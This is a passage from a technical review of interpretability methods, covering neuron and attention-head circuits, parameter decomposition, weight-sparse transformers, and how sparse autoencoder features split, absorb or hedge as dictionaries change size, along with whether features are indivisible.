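In another experiment, they asked a version of the model trained for conversation to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP identified 257 important neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single neuron changed the top answer from the capital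 to the state.

That neuron is useful without being split, while the other groups show that merging neurons helps. The "Texas" group explains how the model gets from Dallas to Austin better than either of its two neurons does. But the 23 neurons were chosen by hand from 257, which leaves most of the circuit unexplained, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They want principled ways to cluster neurons, which would make the grain coarser.

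### Attention heads

An attention head can carry several functions because it chooses where to look and what to copy separately. When it updates token $i$, it adds

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

to the residual stream. Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the head gives to that token. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines which information the head copies and in which directions it writes it.

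Suppose a head attends from a verb back to its subject. It could copy whether the subject is plural, which helps the model choose between "is" and "are", and whether the subject is a person, which helps it choose between "who" and "which". These are constituents of the head's output, and both can be active at once. In computer code, where there are no verbs, the same head might attend to an opening bracket instead. Separating its behavior on code from its behavior on verbs would be a division by case.

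An exact way to split what the head copies is a singular value decomposition,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Part $k$ measures how far the incoming vector points along $v_k$ and writes that amount, multiplied by $\sigma_k$, along $u_k$. The number of parts is at most the head's internal dimension, which is 128 for a head in Llama 3.1 8B. If one part carried grammatical number and another carried personhood, disabling the first should harm the choice between "is" and "are" but not the choice between "who" and "which". This prediction does not follow from treating the head as a single unit.

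The parts that singular value decomposition finds in an attention head may not match the head's functions, because singular vectors have to be perpendicular. If the head reads number and personhood along directions 60 degrees apart, with equal strength, and writes them in perpendicular directions, the decomposition returns one part that reads the sum of the two directions and another that reads their difference. Disabling either part would disturb both functions, even though the head computes them separately.

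Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that singular value decomposition cannot return more parts than the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions it can read. A matrix that handles five features in two dimensions has at most two singular parts, so the method cannot isolate all five features. They also cite evidence that a representation can be spread over several heads. A single head may therefore be too large a unit for one function and too small for another.

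Splitting a head's attention pattern is harder, because the weights $A_{ij}$ come from a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Although each score is a sum of contributions, the resulting weight is not. Suppose two tokens compete for the head's attention, and two contributions each raise the first token's score by ln 3. With neither contribution, the first token gets a weight of 0.5. Either one alone raises this to 0.75, and both together raise it to 0.9. The second contribution therefore adds 0.25 if the first is absent and 0.15 if it is present, so a researcher cannot describe its effect on the weight without mentioning the first.

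A simpler approach is to divide a head's input by source. The input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, and researchers can keep some of those outputs while replacing others. Arora and colleagues reproduce results for Llama 3.1 from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits from whole heads and whole MLPs. One score measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is perfect. A method that kept or removed whole components averaged 0.45 over five tasks, while a similar method that kept or removed individual connections averaged 0.08. Random selection scored 0.74.

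The comparison measures the size of both kinds of circuit in connections, so the second method did better with the same number of connections. The comparison does not separate the results for heads from those for MLPs. It also does not show that a head contains distinct functions, because a single connection may carry several kinds of information. But keeping a head without keeping all of its inputs made these circuits more faithful for their size.

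### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. Each part can span multiple neurons, attention heads and layers. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over many neurons and layers. Removing those weights should change the output on inputs that require the fact and on no others.

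Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the network's weights as one long vector $\theta^*$ and looks for components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each as long as $\theta^*$, such that

$$\theta^* \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c.$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Penalise the difference between the sum of the components and the original weights.
2. For each input, estimate from the network's gradients how much the output depends on each component.
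3. Run the network with only the $k$ components that matter most, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise active components that use many independent directions or several layers, so that each one stays simple.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. The first network compresses five features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and APD found one component for each column. On average, the components pointed in almost the same direction as the columns (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11 per cent too short.

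In the second test, a network with 50 neurons computes 100 functions of the form $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The functions can't each have their own neuron, but APD found a component for every function. Disabling half of the components at random had little effect as long as the ones needed for the current input remained. But some components also computed part of a second function, and this happened more often when the researchers spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

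The number of components, $C$, need not be exact, because some components stop responding to any input during training. For 100 functions, Braun and colleagues started with 130 components. The number active at once, $k$, caused more problems. They fixed it for each batch of inputs, and when a batch had fewer active features than $k$ allowed for, APD spread the functions over extra components. APD was also sensitive to other settings. In a further test on a hand-built network, small changes often led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues describe the successful run they present as cherry-picked.

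The grain also depends on how heavily the objective weights the simplicity of each component. Braun and colleagues derive their objective from description length. Suppose naming an active component, one of $C$ components, takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and describing how much each of its independent directions matters takes $\alpha$ bits. Two one-direction parts that are active together take $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits if they are separate, but $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ if they are merged. If only one is active, merging them adds $\alpha$ bits to describe the inactive one.

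If the two parts are equally common and $q$ is the fraction of each one's uses that it shares with the other, it follows that merging gives a shorter description when

$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha + \log_2 C}.$$

With 1,024 components, the threshold is 0.5 for $\alpha = 5$ and 0.8 for $\alpha = 20$. At $\alpha = 0$, everything merges into a single component, the original network. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component shrinks to a single direction. Braun and colleagues say that $\alpha$ effectively sets the resolution of the decomposition, so anyone using the method still has to choose a grain.

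### Stochastic parameter decomposition

The successor to APD is cheaper and less sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, divide each weight matrix into subcomponents that read one direction and write one direction. There is no longer a $k$ to choose. Instead, a small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, for every input $x$. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number drawn from between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

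$$W(x) = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c \sim \text{Uniform}(g_c(x),\, 1).$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength, including none. Training penalises both changes in the output and high importance, so a subcomponent should keep a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

The randomness keeps the method from treating subcomponents as unused when their effects merely cancel. If two subcomponents have equal and opposite effects, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. The random numbers weaken the two by different amounts, so the output changes, which shows that neither is dispensable.

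On the network with five features in two dimensions, SPD recovered both the direction and length of the columns. Bushnaq and colleagues then made the problem harder by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two steps. A transcoder could represent this layer with more and more latents, each covering a narrower case. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the layer but used only two, the minimum for a two-dimensional identity matrix.

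The reason is that the parts must add up to the original weights. Suppose the five feature directions form a regular pentagon, as they often do in this model. Five parts, one for each direction, add up to the identity if each has a strength of 2/5. But when only one feature is present, its part passes on only 2/5 of the signal, so the other parts must stay on. Giving each part full strength would solve this, but the five would then add up to 5/2 times the identity.

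The same constraint prevents splitting a component by case when the cases use the same weights. If the network uses one set of weights for numbers in both dates and percentages, separate components for dates and percentages would each need the whole set, so together they would add up to twice those weights. Cutting the set in half would make both halves necessary in both cases, which raises the penalty. SAEs have no such constraint on what their latents add up to.

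SPD also gave a different result from APD for the network that computes 100 functions. In the matrix leading into the neurons, both methods found 100 parts, one for each function. In the matrix leading out, APD found about 100 parts, but SPD found 50 that were active together on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues treat these 50 as a single component and attribute APD's result to a bad choice of $k$.

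They had not known in advance which answer was right for the outgoing matrix, so the method was not recovering a known mechanism there. They preferred a single component because that decomposition matched the original network more closely and its subcomponents did not respond to secondary features. Those are good reasons, but the method is easier to trust on the incoming matrix, where the expected answer did not come from the method.

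An importance penalty that is too weak or too strong can produce the wrong grain. When the penalty was too weak, several subcomponents of the incoming matrix were active for the same feature. When it was too strong, the outgoing matrix split into roughly one part per feature, much as in APD. The importance values then fell well below 1, and the network's outputs became less accurate. Researchers can use that loss of accuracy as a warning even when they do not know the right number of parts.

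SPD finds one-direction pieces within single layers, and researchers must then decide which pieces belong together. In the toy models, the 50 pieces that always act together are an obvious group. A trained language model will contain many pieces that are active together only some of the time. Merging them requires a threshold, and setting it means making the same choice that $\alpha$ controlled in APD. The results for functions spread over two or three layers varied with the random starting values, and none of the networks in either paper had attention heads.

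### Training networks that need less splitting

A different approach is to train a network whose original units are easier to use. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) forces most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The model is then pruned separately for each of several simple, hand-made tasks, keeping only the units the task needs and setting the rest to their average activations.

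The resulting circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Many of their neurons corresponded to natural concepts and had a few simple connections. Having fewer connections addresses the main weakness of the neuron circuits in Llama, which had few neurons but very many connections.

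Comparing models with equal loss hides the drawbacks of weight sparsity. Gao and colleagues report that making the weights sparser improves interpretability but reduces capability. In their Alignment Forum post, they say that the models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method will probably never be used to train frontier models directly. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

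Researchers have also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the two, and they require models that mix sparse and dense layers to perform well. Without such a link, an explanation of the sparse model is little evidence of how the dense one works, because the dense one may compute the same outputs differently. The results are preliminary.

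Even within the sparse model, a small circuit may misrepresent how the model does a task. The LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results on three language tasks but gives four lines of evidence that the pruning method produces unfaithful circuits. It warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. Pruning selects a small set of units that can do the task, and those units may do it in a way the full model normally does not.

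More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether each nonzero weight has its own explanation, using weight-sparse models and a dense control, Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed, far more than in dense ones. The paper notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that works on one kind of text may fail on another. According to the paper, researchers have yet to find an interpretable way to divide the weights of dense models.

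### Where finer parts helped

Each experiment compares a larger unit with smaller or alternative parts, but what is counted differs between experiments, so their numbers are not on the same scale.

| Original unit | Parts compared with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | SAE latents | Circuits of about the same size for equal faithfulness |
| Whole heads and MLPs | Their separate connections | Average distance from perfect faithfulness fell from 0.45 to 0.08 |
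| Toy network's incoming matrix | 100 subcomponents | One subcomponent needed for each active feature |
| Toy network's outgoing matrix | 50 subcomponents | All needed on every input |

Splitting helped when the network didn't need all of the parts for a given input or task. A function in the toy network needs only one subcomponent of the incoming matrix, so an explanation of that function can leave out the other 99. But the function needs the whole outgoing matrix, so listing that matrix as 50 pieces only makes the explanation longer.

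Although neurons tie with latents, latents may have one advantage that has not been tested. A neuron that carries both grammatical number and some unrelated signal can stay in a verb-agreement circuit without lowering its faithfulness, because faithfulness is measured only on the choice of verb. Removing that neuron might also harm the model on unrelated text, whereas removing a latent for grammatical number might not. If so, latents would explain the effects of an intervention better, even though they do not make the circuit smaller. Researchers could test this by disabling each kind of circuit and comparing the damage to other tasks.

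## Splitting learned features by enlarging the dictionary

A model's designers fix its neurons, heads and weight matrices, but the researchers who train an SAE choose how many latents it has. Choosing more is the easiest way to get finer units. However, it is hard to tell whether the extra latents are pieces of old ones or entirely new, because a larger SAE is trained from scratch and its latents have no labels linking them to earlier ones. The larger base64 dictionary's better score, for example, could have come from either kind.

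### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues devised SAE stitching to separate these two sources of improvement. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, using the same data and sparsity penalty. The number of latents doubled from each SAE to the next, from 768 to 98,304. The last column below shows what share of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

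| Latents | L0 | Mean squared error | Benefit retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 93.7% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 95.8% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 97.0% |

The first doubling of the dictionary cuts the error by 18 per cent and the last by only 6 per cent. Beyond 3,072 latents, the number of latents active on a token hardly changes.

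An SAE reconstructs an activation as a sum with one term for each latent, so a researcher can add a latent's term from a large SAE to a small SAE's sum without retraining either. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of a direction for which the small SAE has no latent. This adds 9 to the squared error, and adding a latent that supplies the 3 units removes it. But if the small SAE already supplies 2.8 of the 3 units, adding the same latent brings the total to 5.8 and raises the squared error from 0.04 to 7.84. The error falls when the added latent supplies something the small SAE lacks and rises when it repeats what the small SAE already has.

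Trying every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues use the latents' decoder directions as a shortcut. They compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the most similar latent in the smaller one.
2. If the similarity is below 0.7, class the latent as novel and add it to the smaller SAE.
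3. If it is above 0.7, class it as a reconstruction latent and link it to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles that closely.
4. Take each linked group in turn, remove its members that came from the smaller SAE, and insert those from the larger one.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in the smaller one. Chance differences between training runs would produce far fewer, since two SAEs of the same size matched on 94 per cent of their latents. One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. When this latent is active, reconstruction error rises by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The same pattern holds on average across all 657.

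Adding the novel latents lowers the smaller SAE's error by almost 10 per cent, about half the improvement that comes from doubling the dictionary. Leask and colleagues report in one place that the swaps reduce the error on average and in another that they generally increase it. Both could be true if most swaps increase it slightly and a few reduce it a lot. A swap almost always increases sparsity by lowering L0.

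The experiment shows that some new latents in a larger dictionary add information about the activations that the smaller SAE had lost, while others recode information it already had so that fewer latents are active at once. Recoding can replace one latent with several narrower ones, as in ordinary feature splitting, or combine several into one. Leask and colleagues found reconstruction latents that closely matched more than one latent in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". They then used meta-SAEs to try to take such compounds apart.

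The cosine threshold of 0.7 can misclassify compounds. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and contribute equally, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as recoding. A compound of three such parts, such as "large blue square", has a similarity of 0.58 to each and would count as novel, although the smaller SAE already has all three parts. Adding the compound to the smaller SAE would raise the error, which would show that it isn't novel. Leask and colleagues found that latents below the threshold tend to reduce the error when added, so the threshold classifies most of them correctly. But they chose 0.7 by inspecting the results for GPT-2, and the best threshold for two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 was 0.4.

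A latent also counts as novel only relative to the smaller dictionary. The test shows that it describes some variation in the activations, but not whether GPT-2 uses that variation.

### Splitting a property with only two values

A larger dictionary can also divide a property that has no relevant subdivisions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, found this in GPT-2 Small with a recipient-naming task like the one in the Pythia experiment. A typical prompt would be "After Anna and Paul arrived, Paul gave the keys to", with the right answer "Anna". Three properties describe each prompt: the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which of the two comes first, which is binary.

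Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary by hand. They computed the vector for each value of a property by averaging the activations over all prompts with that value and subtracting the average over all prompts. They could then change a property by subtracting the vector for its old value and adding the vector for its new one. In more than 80 per cent of cases at the places they tested, the model gave the same answer after this edit as it did when they inserted the activations from a real prompt with the changed property. Two vectors, one for each order, therefore described the order of the names well.

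Makelov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from the same prompts. In one attention head, the SAEs consistently used ten or more latents to represent the order of the names. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts, the sets hardly overlapped, and no recognisable property distinguished one set from another. They call this over-splitting. Similar latents appeared when they changed the random starting values or the training prompts, so overfitting alone does not explain them.

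The SAEs could have used these latents for something else. In the same head, they divided the recipient property into latents for many individual names but found few for givers' names, although removing either property changed the model's preference by about the same amount. The vectors for givers' names are slightly shorter, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank the recipients' vectors, more latents for givers appeared.

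Makelov and colleagues used a toy model to show that training can favour over-splitting. Each activation in the model comes from one of two round clouds of points, with equal probability. A wide SAE with suitably random directions achieves a lower loss than an SAE with one latent for each cloud, which would seem to be the ideal. This holds however heavily the loss penalises active latents and however much training data there is.

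A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a single latent with a direction $u$ of length 1 reconstructs a point $x$, and that the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$ times the latent's activation. The best activation is $u \cdot x - \lambda/2$, and the loss is then

$$\|x\|^2 - (u\cdot x - \lambda/2)^2.$$

As long as the activation is positive, the loss falls as $u$ points more directly at $x$. For the point (10, 2) in a cloud centred on (10, 0), with $\lambda = 1$, a latent aimed at the centre has a loss of 13.75 and one aimed at the point has a loss of about 9.95. With enough latents scattered around the centre, almost every point will have a latent that points more directly at it than the central one does. The wide SAE can use these latents to lower its loss if its encoder can activate roughly one of them at a time. It then records more accurately where each point lies within its cloud,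 but in this toy model that position is noise.

Makelov and colleagues avoid calling over-splitting a failure of the SAE, because the best sparse description of the activations may not include the binary property. But for explaining the model's answer, ten latents for the order of two names are worse than two unless the model responds to them differently.

### Feature absorption

The activity of the number latent discussed earlier always equalled the sum of its two replacements' activities. Real dictionaries often lack such an exact relation. A larger dictionary may contain specific latents alongside one that looks like the original general latent, and the general latent may then fail to fire on cases that the specific ones cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*.

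The main example is an SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. One of its roughly 16,000 latents seems to detect tokens that start with S, and does so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 measures accuracy by penalising both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1. But the latent does not fire on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Absorption arises when features form a hierarchy, so that the specific one never occurs without the general one. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ a perpendicular direction for "short", both of length 1. The word "short" has the activation $f_1 + f_2$, and the obvious way to represent it is to activate two latents. Alternatively, the SAE can add a fraction $\delta$ of the general direction to the specific latent and reduce the general latent's activity by the same fraction. The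 reconstruction remains perfect:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The two activations now sum to $2 - \delta$ instead of 2, so a penalty on that sum favours full absorption, with $\delta = 1$. Chanin and colleagues prove this without fixing the length of the decoder directions. Many SAEs keep them at length 1, so the specific latent's activation has to rise to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The sum still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1, so the penalty still favours full absorption.

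They confirmed the result with a toy model of four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE found all four. When they made one feature occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the other, more general feature, even though it had enough latents to represent each feature separately. The general feature's latent still had the correct decoder direction, so the error was visible only in which inputs activated it.

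Absorption was partial when the specific feature occurred together with the general one only 95 per cent of the time. The general latent still fired on inputs with both features, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength. Absorption also appeared in SAEs that cap the number of active latents instead of using a sparsity penalty.

The "short" latent could have fired for reasons unrelated to spelling, so Chanin and colleagues tested its effect. They gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. Disabling the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. They then removed only the latent's component along the "starts with S" direction, which they had found with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. After that, disabling the latent had no significant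 effect. The latent's cosine similarity to the probe is only 0.12, but it fires about five times as strongly as the general latent, so it contributes a similar amount.

To measure how often this happens, they looked for words where the probe recognised the first letter but none of the latents for that letter fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent had some component along the probe's direction and a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

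Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some trained for the study on two other models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. The measured rate probably underestimates the problem because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly absorb a feature. The measurement covers only the first 18 layers because attention has moved the information to a later token after that point.

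Splitting doesn't have to leave such gaps. In another SAE, "starts with L" had split into one latent for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. A classifier's F1 score was about 0.08 higher with both latents than with only one, and a third latent added almost nothing. A researcher can use the two latents separately or together as a single coarse unit. After absorption, a researcher would have to find every specific latent that has taken over part of the coarse unit to recover it.

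Enlarging the dictionary can therefore make a general latent less reliable even though its label stays the same. If someone uses the latent to detect deceptive behaviour, for example, its strongest examples could all fit the label while it misses some kinds of deception entirely.

### Feature hedging

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but makes the opposite error more likely. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show that when an SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, it blends part of one into the latent for the other. They attribute this blending to the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity.

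Suppose an SAE has only one latent, which reads and writes along the same direction, and there are two perpendicular features of length 1, the second occurring only with the first. In one of their cases, the first occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and both occur on 10 per cent. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from the missing second feature. Turning the latent about 17 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to about 0.07. This slightly increases the error when the first feature occurs alone, but reduces it by more when both are present.

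If the second feature occurs only alongside the first, a stronger sparsity penalty does not fix this, because the blended latent fires on exactly the same inputs as the pure one. If the second feature can also occur alone, the penalty can help, because responding to that feature makes the latent fire more often. When the features tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative component of the second feature.

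To look for hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to each trained SAE and continued training. For comparison, they also trained the original SAEs for the same number of extra tokens. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should shift along the new latent's direction. Absorption would not cause this shift, because it changes when the general latent fires but not its decoder direction.

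For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the shift was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 came to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in web pages to link to style sheets, among other things.

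Hedging complicates any comparison of two grains. A single base64 latent in a small dictionary may not be the sum of the letter and digit latents in a larger one, because it may also contain parts of other features that tend to occur with base64. If the larger dictionary gives a better explanation, the improvement could come entirely from removing those parts rather than from splitting the latent. A researcher could test this by adding the finer latents together into a coarse unit and comparing that unit with its parts.

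### Keeping general and specific latents together

Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to prevent absorption, naming them after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training scores several reconstructions, each using only the latents up to a certain point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda S_m\right),$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $S_m$ is their sparsity penalty. The early latents have to do a reasonable job alone, which favours common, general features.

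Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On the word "short", an ordinary SAE can silence the general latent without increasing its reconstruction error, because the specific latent can reconstruct the "starts with S" direction as well. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group has to reconstruct the input without the specific latent. Its squared error is 1 if the general latent fires, because the "short" direction is missing, and 2 if the general latent is silent. When the sparsity penalty is small, this extra error is larger than the penalty the SAE avoids by silencing the general latent.

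The drawback is more hedging, since the first group is in effect a very narrow SAE. But absorption makes the general latent's encoder respond less to the specific feature, while hedging makes it respond more. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave each group's loss its own weight, hoping the two errors would cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group produced almost perfect latents.

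They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with groups ending at 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, and gave each group a fixed fraction of the weight of the next larger one. A fraction of 0 gives an ordinary SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. The best fraction was about 0.75, which gives the smallest group 32 per cent of the weight of the full dictionary.

With that fraction, the SAEs beat both alternatives on a measure of feature splitting, on classification using only a few latents, and on a test of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact. They still did well on absorption. However, SAEs with larger fractions scored better on another test, which should measure much the same thing as the concept-removal test, and Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain the disagreement. They don't expect one set of weights to suit every feature, because the right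 balance depends on how often the features occur together.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each latent below the top layer can have a parent in a higher layer, and it can fire only when its parent does. If "starts with S" is the parent of "short", then "starts with S" must be active whenever "short" is. Training also requires the top layer, the top two layers and so on to each reconstruct the activation, much as in a Matryoshka SAE.

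During training, the method periodically reassigns latents that have stopped firing and gives more children to parents that fire often or leave large errors, so researchers don't have to choose the parents. Without this step, many specific latents could end up under parents that are rarely active, and so never learn anything.

Two latents can fire together without one being a special case of the other. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", that was active whenever any of three others was. Two covered narrower kinds of time expression, but the third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the time latent fired only weakly and for no apparent reason. Another latent had no clear meaning but fired on a fifth of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of almost every other latent.

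They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect when the specific latent is active, and use the probe's direction as the best representation of the specific concept. Both latents' decoder directions must align with it. The political latent fails this condition because the time latent's direction contributes little to political words. The condition guards against one kind of false hierarchy, but the probe learns from the SAE's own activations, so it can't show whether the language model uses the relationship.

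Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs find many more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier designs. At an L0 of 80, a four-layer Tree SAE matched or beat a four-layer Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on splitting, absorption, the model's prediction loss and the share of false pairs. As the dictionaries grew, it continued to perform about as well as Matryoshka SAEs.

A tree also restricts what the dictionary can represent, because each latent has only one parent but "blue square" is a special case of both "blue" and "square". Latents that combine a token with a context, as the base64 latents may do, would have the same problem. A latent counts as active at any strength above zero, so the general latent could satisfy the rule by firing only faintly whenever a specific one takes over its role. Only the reconstruction loss discourages this partial absorption.

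### Whether the pieces have different effects

All these designs mainly measure how well a dictionary represents activations and concepts. To justify a split in an explanation of the model, researchers also need to know whether later layers respond differently to the pieces. None of the experiments on stitching, over-splitting, absorption or hedging shows whether they do.

The absorption experiment comes closest. It shows that the "short" latent affects the model's answer through the same direction as the general latent does on other words. The two latents therefore have the same effect on different inputs when the task is to name a first letter. The "short" latent presumably also represents the word's meaning, but the experiment tested only for effects on the first letter.

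In a second experiment, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tried to change the letter the model named. They switched off the latent for the correct letter and set the latent for another letter to its usual strength. This worked better with SAEs of about 16,000 latents than with those of about 65,000. Even with the best SAEs, the edit worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption could explain both results, because switching off the general latent has no effect on a word whose letter information is in a specific latent. If so, the smaller dictionary gave better control over this behaviour because it kept more of the general feature in one latent.

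The capital and lower-case latents for L would make a good test of whether the model treats the pieces of a split differently. The classifier's improvement shows only that each latent detects words the other misses. For the word "lamp", a researcher could replace the lower-case latent's contribution with the capital one's, scaled to keep the amount of "starts with L" the same. If the split matters only for capitalisation, the model should still name L as the first letter but become more likely to describe the word as capitalised. Any change of that size might disturb the output, so the researcher would need to compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size that also preserves the "starts with L" component.

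The same experiment could show whether the ten latents for the order of two names are worth keeping separate. If replacing one latent with another for the same order changes the model's answer no more than a random change does, one latent per order would explain that answer equally well.

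## Whether features are indivisible

Many researchers have hoped that splitting would come to a natural end. If a network's features have no smaller parts, then anyone who finds them can stop dividing, whatever behaviour they want to explain. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define a feature as a fundamental unit of a network's representations that "cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". They call features representational atoms and compare them to the cells of an organism. Cells have parts, so the comparison fits the weaker claim that features are basic for some purposes. But the definition makes the stronger claim that features are indivisible, and the early hope that a large enough SAE would find a network's "true features" relied on the same claim.

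Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good alternative, a complete set includes every feature needed to explain the network, and an atomic set contains no unit that can be split into smaller ones. A set can have one of these properties without the others. For example, SAE stitching showed that small SAEs are incomplete but did not show whether their latents are atomic.

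Some definitions of a feature allow it to have parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that corresponds to a concept people can understand, and expects interventions on it to change behaviour related to that concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions and circuit components, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

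### Four senses of "indivisible"

People who disagree about whether features are indivisible may have different properties in mind.

| Sense | A unit is indivisible if |
|---|---|
| Geometric | its direction is not a sum of a few other directions in some dictionary |
| Statistical | its values on ordinary inputs do not separate into independent or mutually exclusive parts |
| Causal | none of its parts has an effect of its own |
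| Explanatory | describing its parts separately does not improve the explanation of a given target |

The geometric sense must include the limit "a few", because without a limit any direction is a sum of others. Bereska and Gavves's definition is closest to the statistical sense, since it refers to independent factors.

A unit can be divisible geometrically but indivisible in its effect on the network. Suppose an activation always contains two perpendicular directions, each with magnitude 1, and the only neuron that reads them adds their magnitudes and fires if the total is above 1.5. Removing either direction lowers the total to 1 and stops the neuron from firing. Because neither direction has an effect that the other lacks, the pair functions as a single unit for this neuron.

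Evidence that a feature is indivisible in one sense is therefore not necessarily evidence that it is indivisible in another. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about features in general. They grade claims on a scale from a feature's presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and reserve the upper end for claims backed by interventions.

### What meta-SAEs find

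A latent's decoder direction is a list of numbers, like an activation, so one can train an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues did this with the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, rebuilds each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents, using about four on average.

The meta-latents are often easy to interpret. A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby split into sports, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with R. A latent for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

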